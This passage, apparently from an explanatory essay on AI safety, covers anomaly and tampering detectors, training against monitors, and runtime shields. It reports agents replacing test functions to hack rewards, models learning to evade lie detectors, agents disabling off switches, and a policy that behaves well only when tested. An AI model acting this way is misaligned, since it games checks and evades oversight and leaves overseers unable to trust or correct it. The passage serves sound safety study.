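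Designers can also waive the penalty for anomalies that the robot honestly reports. Suppose that in any hour when it reports suspect readings, it gets a small fixed reward instead of its usual one. With a fixed reward of 4, the drip line averages about 10.1 an hour and ordinary watering just under 10, so the robot tries the drip line. The fixed reward has to stay below what the robot gets for honest work, or the robot will report an anomaly every hour and do nothing else.

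However, the robot can itself compare the probes with the forecast, so a robot that tampers can report an anomaly only when it is about to fail the check. If tampering earns 100 and the check catches it 90% of the time, the robot averages 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, which is more than honest work earns. At a detection rate of 95%, tampering would average 8.8, which is less than honest work earns. The waiver has in effect turned the penalty into a gate, so it is safe only if the check is good enough to work as one. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the greenhouse after each report and apply the penalty if the robot caused the anomaly. While the predictor is still learning about the drip line, that means an inspection about every four hours.

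## Outside detectors and whether to train on their verdicts

The greenhouse's owner could also take the check out of the robot's reward and use it only to decide when to visit. The check would then be an *external detector*, a monitor for anomalies or tampering whose verdict is not a term in the agent's objective. The robot would have no reason to avoid the drip line, because an alarm would not lower its reward. It would also have no reason to look after its probes, so the owner would depend entirely on the detector to recognise tampering that nobody had described in advance.

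### Learning what normal looks like

An anomaly detector starts from a record of operation that people trust, and scores each new case by how far it departs from that record. A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, d, which takes account of how quantities normally vary together. For two quantities,

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are their distances from average, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation.

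Suppose daily water use and the moisture reading have a correlation of 0.8 in the greenhouse's trusted record. On a day when both are one standard deviation above average, d is about 1.1. On a day when water use is one standard deviation below average and moisture is one above, d is about 3.2. Each measurement is ordinary by itself, but wet soil after little watering is unusual, so the detector can flag probes in a cup without information about cups. It would miss a robot that ran the usual amount of water down the drain and stood its probes in damp soil.

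For a neural network, the detector can apply the same formula to thousands of the network's internal numbers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. The detectors learned either from trusted, easy Alice questions alone or from those plus unlabelled test questions. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with new names.

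The usual measure for such tests is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the better detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many detectors scored close to 0.5 on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

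An earlier version of the test always used the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues varied the names, detection usually got worse, so the earlier detectors had probably recognised a name instead of faulty reasoning. Tasks that were easy for one detector also tended to be easy for the others, which limits what an owner could gain by running several.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different score. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its loss, or error, on each example changes. If the network handles a new example the same way as the trusted ones, the loss on that example should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted ones. A low correlation marks the example as anomalous.

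They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, such as a checkerboard patch that makes an image classifier answer "airplane". Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when the models had been altered to defeat detectors that monitor internal activity.

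Backdoors may be an unusually easy target, though. An attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor has to rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary behaviour. Keenan and colleagues argue that this is why their method can find it. A robot that carries its probes to a cup uses the same arm and planning as it does for watering, so the two behaviours may be much less cleanly separated in its weights.

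### When every measurement agrees

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides a test for the case where comparing sensors cannot reveal that they are all wrong. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and a hidden label for whether the outcome really occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted examples include *fake positives*, in which every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur, as with the two probes in the same cup.

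| Dataset | What the text contains | Measurements | A fake positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and altered functions imitate it |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records | The AI forges the evidence |
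| Text properties | Instructions to rewrite a passage if certain conditions hold | Whether the result is cheerful, makes predictions and mentions a film | Other instructions add the same features |
| Function correctness | A program and its tests | The result of each test | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Real and fake positives have identical measurements, so a detector has to use other information. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. To do this accurately, the model has to account for altered functions that make an empty vault look full, so its internal activity may represent the tampering. The researchers then tried several ways of finding that representation without the hidden labels.

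The most successful method overall was *probing for evidence of tampering*. When tampering changes one measurement but not another, the two disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish examples with disagreeing measurements from trusted examples. They then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. In the greenhouse, the probe would learn from hours when one moisture sensor was in the cup and the other in the soil, then have to recognise hours when both were in the cup.

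A second technique, *dirtiness probing*, is closer to ordinary anomaly detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, assuming that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third technique trains a probe on trusted examples after removing from the model's activations the information that all measurements are positive. *Exclusion fine-tuning* withholds some untrusted examples during training, so that the model is less likely to treat signs of tampering as signs of success.

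On the vault programs, all four clearly beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted examples alone. The paper's summary table describes their performance as close to that of a classifier trained on the hidden labels, but its main text says it was not close. Probing for evidence of tampering also did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it beat the baselines on text properties. Exclusion fine-tuning failed on the stories. On function correctness, none of the four did much better than the baselines.

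A plausible cause of this pattern is that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the last two datasets. For example, a function that doubles a number when it should add two has not interfered with anything, and if another test exposes it, the result is an ordinary failed test. The best technique therefore depends on tampering that sometimes fails visibly. A robot that always moved both probes at once would supply no examples of failed tampering to learn from. The technique also needs several measurements of the same outcome, which may not exist for a task such as judging whether a piece of research is promising.

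Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to do it, and their largest model had seven billion parameters. Working agents have since produced real cases of tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites studies in which agents disabled test assertions, leaked labels or falsified intermediate results. It focuses on agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs and tests them, because later versions inherit a corrupted test and may add to the damage. A detector that learned what was normal from recent versions would come to classify the corruption as normal, much as a predictor does when it keeps learning from the cup.

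### A good reading for an unusual reason

The diamond comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, describes a vault with cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The proposal has three steps:

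1. Collect cases without tampering in which the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own calculations, for why it makes this prediction.
3. When a new plan leads to the same prediction, test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of video. The picture does not change, but the usual explanation for it, that light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed object, no longer holds. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, this method would flag a situation based on whether the model handles it in a new way, regardless of how strange it looks.

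The trusted cases may include some unnoticed tampering, so ARC allows for it in a small share of them, ε. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the good readings might be the complete set of legitimate mechanisms. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

Suppose the greenhouse's moisture readings are good because of the hose 94.9% of the time, rain through an open roof 5% of the time, and tampering 0.1% of the time, and that ε is 1%. The hose and rain together explain 99.9% of the good readings, so they might be the complete set of causes, and the detector flags tampering. No set without rain reaches 99%, so the detector does not flag rain.

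If rain accounted for only 0.5% and the hose for 99.4%, the hose alone would explain more than 99%, so the detector would flag rain as well. It would certainly flag a new drip line, which does not appear in the record. ARC considers this a severe problem because the detector would flag a creative solution just as it would flag a fraud.

A possible remedy uses two sensors. If the AI stops a thief in a new way, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give good readings because the diamond is there. If someone tampers with both, the nearest common cause of the readings is further back, in the tamperer's plan. The detector could therefore accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe as long as the two readings agree because of the diamond. ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations in general.

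ARC's researchers also considered detecting tampering by deleting parts of each plan and using the model to predict whether the sensors would then conflict. If the robot carries out only half of an honest watering plan, the bed may be dry, but both probes will show that it is dry. If it carries out half of a plan to move both probes, their readings will conflict. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible subsets, so the search would need shortcuts. The method would also wrongly flag an honest plan to defend both probes from vandals trying to move them, because half of that defence would leave one probe exposed.

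All of this assumes that a computer can tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to explain why this is doubtful. The test checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for some chosen number a. If n is prime, they always do. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. It passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, the number one less than 561.

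Someone who knew only the Fermat test would mistake 561 for a prime. Similarly, a model might predict good camera pictures by the same calculation whether the diamond is safe or someone has forged the pictures, with nothing inside the model to distinguish the two cases. In that case, neither interpretability tools nor rewards for honest answers would help, because there would be no usable test for tampering to find or learn.

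There are better tests for primes, and ARC knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that no efficient test could separate. But mathematicians didn't find the better prime tests until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. In the essay, ARC guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. It still considered the idea worth pursuing because success would be so useful.

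The essay's fallback is to strengthen the sensors until tampering is harder than doing the job, or at least until nobody could tamper with them by accident. In the second case, the detector might look for deliberate tampering in the part of the AI that proposes plans. The essay warns that with strong sensors alone, the most capable systems would still have a motive to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. ARC still describes its work as theoretical research on how to produce formal explanations of what neural networks do, so turning the idea into a detector that a greenhouse could use would take more work.

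### What to do with a verdict

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors as triggers for automated safeguards or human review. During training, developers can also discard the flagged sample or penalise it.

| Response to a flag | Effect when the detector is right | Effect when it misses tampering | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert a person | Someone investigates | Tampering continues | A wasted visit |
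| Halt the agent | Tampering stops | Tampering continues | Lost work |
| Screen out the sample | Training ignores the tampering | Training rewards the tampering | Less training data |
| Penalise the sample | Training discourages the tampering | Training rewards the tampering | Training discourages honest work |

Alerts work only if someone can judge the flagged case, and ARC points out that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some settings. Penalising flagged cases makes the detector part of the objective, which brings all the problems of putting a check in the reward. *Screening* discards flagged training samples, so they neither raise nor lower the agent's reward. Undetected tampering still earns reward under screening, and no penalty discourages it.

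Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one problem: four are correct, four cheat and eight are wrong. Correct programs and successful cheats earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. As before, training compares each reward with the group's average. A detector catches three of the four cheats and raises no false alarms.

- **Screening** leaves 13 programs with an average reward of 5/13, or 0.38. The missed cheat is 0.62 above average, so training makes cheating more likely.
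- **A penalty of 1** keeps the three caught cheats in the group with a reward of 0. The average is 5/16, or 0.31. The missed cheat is 0.69 above it, but the caught cheats are together 0.94 below it, so on balance training makes cheating less likely.

With this penalty, the detector has to catch more than two-thirds of the cheats. On a harder problem where only one of the 16 programs was correct, it would have to catch about 92%, because the average score would be lower and an undetected cheat would exceed it by more. A larger penalty would lower the required detection rate.

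### A coding model that could replace its tests

An experiment from December 2025 compared penalties with screening on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model worked on medium and hard programming problems and earned reward when its code passed the tests. A loophole let it replace the function that ran the tests by including its own version. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention the loophole. The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

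Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, it discovered the loophole within the first 80 to 100 or so of the 200 training steps. By the end, it hacked in 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The final evaluation varied the function's name, so the model had learned to do more than repeat one phrase. A model trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked.

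The researchers then added monitors. One was perfect because it compared each answer with the real tests. They made two worse versions of it by reversing some of its verdicts. Another monitor was a probe of the original model's internal activity, and the last was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge. They tried each monitor with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, and with screening, and ran each combination three times.

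| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With penalties | With screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | About 80% with penalties | 0% hacking | One of three runs failed |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Largely prevented hacking | Two of three runs failed |

Surprisingly, screening with a perfect monitor still allowed some hacking. The monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so training continued to reward correct answers that also replaced the test function. Replacing the test function became more common, and some actual hacking seems to have come with it. Penalties actively discouraged hacking and did not have this problem.

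The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, but its accuracy was only about 50%, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. When the model was penalised for answers the judge flagged, hardly any of its answers were hacks, so an accuracy of 50% would mean that about half of the honest ones were penalised. The penalties prevented most hacking but harmed the model's coding.

Inaccurate monitors generally reduced coding ability more when used for penalties than when used for screening. With monitors of equal accuracy, screening left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at coding. This is probably because a penalty applies to the whole answer, so a false alarm discourages any good code in it, while a false alarm under screening only removes an example. With a perfect monitor, both methods produced models that were better at coding than a model trained without the loophole.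 The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it.

Screening could also fail abruptly. In one run, the probe eventually discarded more than half of the answers. The few hacks it missed then made up a large share of what was left, and the model quickly learned to hack. Penalties failed in a run with a monitor that was right 90% of the time. A few hacks escaped the penalty early on, which raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all answers. Hacking averaged 15% across that monitor's three runs, which was worse than with the less accurate probe. The type of error a monitor makes may matter more than its overall accuracy.

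(The researchers also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, then removing this instruction afterwards. The protection was modest and varied greatly between runs.)

Overall, the experiment favours training on the verdict. Penalties from a poor judge did more to prevent hacking than screening with the same judge, and an imperfect probe prevented it completely. But each method had only 15 runs, three for each of five monitors. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs under screening and one under penalties. If the methods were equally risky, five failures would split at least this unevenly by chance about a third of the time.

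In the runs that failed, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The researchers saw some evidence that the model was learning to escape detection, but there were too few failed runs to be sure.

### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied that danger in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a question, one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an executive asks whether anything went wrong recently, and an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the conversations.

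The detector did not reward the model directly. It influenced simulated people who chose between the two answers, and the model then learned from their choices. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the people preferred a lie if they did not know it was one. With a detection rate of p, a model that lied without regard to the detector would average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

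This is less than 1, the value of telling the truth, whenever p is above one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be good enough, if the model cannot tell which lies it will catch.

Cundy and Gleave trained some models with group relative policy optimisation, which learns from the model's own answers. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would receive an average reward of only 0.29, but the trained model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of these lies escaped the detector. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies. The change was abrupt, with models lying more than 85% of the time when the detection rate was below about 70% to 75%.

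The condition for an effective penalty, p/q > G/H, treats the detection rate p as fixed, but this experiment shows how far training can reduce it. Designers who measure p on ordinary lies before training may greatly overestimate how many of the trained model's lies the detector will catch.

The training algorithm also affected how often the model lied. *Direct preference optimisation* learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, and the model does not generate answers during training. It led to a lie rate of 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies, and the rate stayed below 25% across realistic detectors, rising gradually as the detector got worse. Both algorithms used the same conversations and choices. The results probably differed because a model trained on its own answers finds out which of them earn high reward, while one trained on fixed pairs has little opportunity to discover what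 the detector misses.

The original model was largely honest, so the usual penalty for diverging from it, weighted by β, also protected against lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected lies, and raising β reduced lying towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. β had no significant effect on direct preference optimisation.

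| Condition | More likely to produce honesty | More likely to produce evasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Above 90% | Below about 70% |
| Algorithm | Learns from fixed pairs of answers | Learns from the model's own answers |
| Tie to an honest original model | Strong | Weak |

Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a detector can be safe under the conditions in the middle column, and they recommend keeping further monitors out of training. The coding experiment is consistent with this. Its judge caught most hacks, and its penalties kept working even though the model learned from its own answers. The incentives also differed, because an undetected hack earned no more than a correct program, while an undetected lie in Cundy and Gleave's experiment earned twice as much as the truth.

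In the lie-detector study, catching more lies added relatively few false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it flagged one in 100. Because someone has to review each flag, developers may be tempted to choose the lower false-alarm rate, but in this experiment that rate could produce an evasive model.

It is unclear whether these thresholds apply to much larger models. The study used one set of conversations, simulated people, and models with at most eight billion parameters. Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might find a detector's weaknesses even when the detector misses few lies. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use low values of β, which would weaken one of the protections. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*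 (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Training on a detector also makes its later verdicts less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced an evasive model. An honest model passes any given test 99% of the time, and an evasive model that has learned to escape this detector passes its test 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is evasive falls only to 9.6%. If a second detector not used in training catches an evasive model 70% of the time, a pass on that detector alone lowers the chance to 3.3%.

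## Runtime verification and its effect on incentives

A detector that learns from examples produces a score, and someone has to decide what to do about it. In *runtime verification*, a program checks the running system against a formal specification and can often block or replace an action. The greenhouse's owner would write down what the robot must never do, and the program would enforce those rules while the owner was away. Even if the robot's reward doesn't mention the rules or the program, blocking an action changes how much reward the robot gets, so the robot may learn to work around the program.

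### From a rule to an intervention

The specification defines which sequences of events are acceptable. Designers often write it in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Two rules for the greenhouse might be:

- G (gripper distance ≥ 10 cm). The robot's gripper never comes within 10 cm of a probe.
- G (probes disagree → X valve closed). Whenever the two probes disagree, the valve is closed one step later.

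At every step, a monitor reads the quantities that the rules mention and checks whether the next action could break a rule. If so, it may raise an alarm, halt the agent or substitute a different action. The rule about the gripper makes tampering harder. The rule about the valve is a self-integrity check, but failing it stops the watering instead of subtracting reward.

Once a rule is broken, it is often too late to respond, so the monitor has to act before a violation occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how with the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

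They treat this as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve setting. The game has 602 states, and an algorithm finds the states from which the controller can obey the rules whatever the environment does. The monitor forbids any action that might lead out of this set. For example, it doesn't let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

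### Backup controllers and shields

The *simplex* design pairs a learned controller with a simpler backup that people trust. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, use one version to keep a pendulum upright:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, and the safeguard simulates its immediate result.
2. From there, the safeguard simulates up to 100 steps under the backup controller.
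3. If the pendulum stays within its limits throughout, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

Another version skips the long simulation and tests whether the predicted state lies in a safe region the designers worked out beforehand. In the greenhouse, the backup might close the valve, retract the gripper and water the bed on a timer. It would probably work less well than the learned controller, but its behaviour would be easy to check.

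*Shielding* works on individual actions. A shield can remove unsafe actions before the robot chooses, or replace the robot's choice only if it is unsafe. With the gripper 12 cm from a probe, a shield would rule out moving it 3 cm closer but leave every safe movement available. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding interferes less than simplex, which imposes one particular action.

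One shield was built for a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the opponent's moves are uncertain. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each turn the snake could take at the next crossing and blocks the turns that are too risky. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. An earlier method, which calculated everything in advance, needed about six hours to look ten steps ahead in a similar setting.

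### Guarantees that depend on a model

A shield's guarantee is proved for a model of the world, so it can fail if the model is wrong. If the tank's valve lets in 3 litres a second, more than the model assumes, opening it at 93 litres can add 9 litres in three seconds, and the tank overflows. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the monitor observes something impossible under the model, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only worlds that fit the model, but in a greenhouse it would be wiser to halt the robot at that point.

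The monitor also needs accurate readings. If the sensor that measures the gripper's position is off by 10 cm, the gripper can touch a probe without the monitor detecting a violation. If both probes are already in the cup, their readings agree, so the rule about the valve never takes effect. The software that lowered the nose of the Airbus A321 was also an automatic safeguard, and it acted on readings from two stuck sensors.

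A rule also covers only what it mentions. A robot that sprays water onto both probes from 15 cm away obeys both greenhouse rules.

### An intervention changes what the agent earns

The drip line example shows how a safeguard affects an agent whose reward has no term for it. If the program parks the robot for the rest of the hour whenever a reading is too far from the forecast, and a parked robot earns nothing, ordinary watering earns an average of 9.97 an hour and the drip line 9.1. These are the same averages as under a gate, so the robot again rejects the drip line, even though it is the better method.

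The robot also gains by disabling the program. If that took an hour, the drip line would then yield its full reward of 12 an hour, about 2 more than ordinary watering. The robot would make up the lost hour's reward in five hours. In a causal influence diagram, a path still runs from the robot's actions through the intervention to its reward.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two ways an agent may try to escape interventions. It can change its surroundings, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch, or it can change its own behaviour so that the supervisor lets it proceed, such as by appearing harmless during an inspection. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions.

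### Learning methods that ignore interventions

Whether an agent responds in these ways depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Based on these rewards alone, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its owner wants it to prefer the trips.

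Two common learning methods treat the shutdowns differently. After each step, *Q-learning* moves its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. *Sarsa* uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′) instead, where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

Once the robot is outside, the best action is to carry a box. Q-learning uses the value of that action even when a shutdown replaces it, so it values the trip at about 1. Sarsa averages the value of carrying a box with the value of being shut down, so it values the trip at about 0.5.

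Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions during learning don't stop it from eventually acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa needs a simple change to have it.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so some interruptions must fail while it is learning. In one schedule, an interruption takes effect at step t with probability 1 − c/ln t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of stop commands would fail after a million steps. With c = 0.01, only 0.07% would fail, but the agent would get much less practice at the actions that people interrupt. A shield that always blocks an action doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent never learns that action's value.

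Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to almost any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that depend on its whole policy. They show that the outcome depends on what the learning method optimises:

| What the method optimises | Example | Response to interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total reward that arrives | Evolution strategies, which vary a policy and favour versions that score well | Takes account of all of them |
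| Value if the best action comes next | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value if the agent's own choice comes next | "Virtual" Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Value given the action that really comes next | "Empirical" Sarsa, the ordinary form | Takes account of later ones but not the present one |

Earlier researchers had suspected that a method's response depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following. Both forms of Sarsa do this, yet they respond differently.

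To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt let agents choose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. In 10% of cases, the environment sends agents to the setting they didn't choose, so that they see both.

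Each method learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The averages below follow from the rewards, and the honest policy is there for comparison.

| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
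| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when tested and otherwise exploits a flaw in the reward function. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here, although they earn the least reward. Agents trained with these methods try to exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor finds out that the reward function is wrong.

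### The cost of ignoring interventions

The −2.6 in the table is one disadvantage. An agent that ignores interventions keeps attempting actions that the supervisor will stop, and it is useless until someone corrects the reward.

An agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two older grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each method treated drunkenness and supervision alike because both replace the action the agent chose with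 another.

Designers can sometimes make an agent treat damage and interruptions differently. Q-learning normally updates its estimate for the action that took place. If it instead updates the estimate for the action the agent intended, the agent treats stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. Designers could use this second update for damage and the usual one for interruptions. This works only if the change to the action depends solely on the situation and the action the agent intended, so it doesn't cover the supervisor who tests the whole policy in a simulation.

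### Punishing or crediting a corrected action

Shielding raises the same question of what reward to record for each action. Suppose the greenhouse robot tries to reach a leaking pipe by a route that passes too close to a probe. The shield sends the gripper by a longer route, and the repair earns a reward of 8. The agent can record 8 for the longer route it took, but it also has to decide what to record for the shorter one.

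If the agent credits the short route with 8, the two routes look equally good, and it may keep proposing the short one indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield is working, but if someone removes the shield, the gripper may hit the probe. If the agent instead records a penalty, say −5, it learns to propose the long route itself. But the shield's verdict is then part of the objective, with the drawbacks of any other penalty.

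Alshiekh and colleagues describe training with and without punishment for unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. In one of their grid worlds, punishment led to worse results. The only agent to find the best path there received no punishment and could rank three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one.

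Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens when the shield is gone. They trained four Snake agents with a reward that encouraged risky attacks on the opponent. For two of them, each blocked action cost 100, as much as losing a game. The strict shield blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and the permissive one blocked only turns with a risk above 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one:

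| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no punishment | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, punishment | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, punishment | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the agent was trained made little difference. Without it, the agent that had learned from its own crashes won most often. Punishment closed less than half of the gap between the two agents in the top rows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a crash is easier to learn from than a shield's punishment for a turn that might cause a crash several steps later.

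### The 880 agents

In the largest early study of this dependence, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 2022. They combined two learning algorithms with four kinds of safeguard and several ways of using the safeguards, and trained each combination from ten random starting points. The agents were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units.

Most of the agents learned to dock a spacecraft in simulation. They started 100 to 150 metres from another craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The safeguard enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft came closer. These are the success rates for agents that trained with the simulating version of simplex, using an algorithm called PPO:

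| Task | Punishment for triggering the safeguard | Success with the safeguard | Success without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the unpunished agents had come to rely on the safeguard to slow them down. Without it, they broke the speed rules on about 148 of the 176 steps in an average attempt. In three dimensions, the punished agents hardly ever triggered the safeguard, so they did no worse without it.

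Agents' dependence on the safeguard also varied with its design. When the safe region was computed in advance, unpunished agents in two dimensions docked 85% of the time with the safeguard and 83% without it. But the docking rate alone understates their dependence, because they also broke the speed rules on about two-thirds of their steps once the safeguard was off.

Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistent method was to punish agents during training without using a safeguard. But their comparison was uneven, because an agent training without a safeguard lost at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, while one training with a safeguard lost only 0.001 for each step on which the safeguard intervened. In two dimensions, agents punished for interventions triggered the simulating safeguard on about 108 steps per attempt and so lost 0.11 in total, compared with a reward of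 1 for docking. They may have relied on the safeguard because the punishment was so small. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the punishment's size for later work.

The results were also noisy. Across the four sets of two-dimensional experiments, plain punishment's success rate without a safeguard ranged from 68% to 93%. Plain punishment doesn't involve a safeguard, so its results should not depend on which one the researchers were studying. The fall from 92% to 34% is much too large to be explained by this noise, but smaller differences between methods may not be.

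The researchers also tried recording the safeguard's action as though the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way with the simulating safeguard docked in two dimensions only 2% of the time, and never without the safeguard. The other learning algorithm rarely docked in any setup, so the docking results mostly describe PPO.

### Keeping the safeguard on

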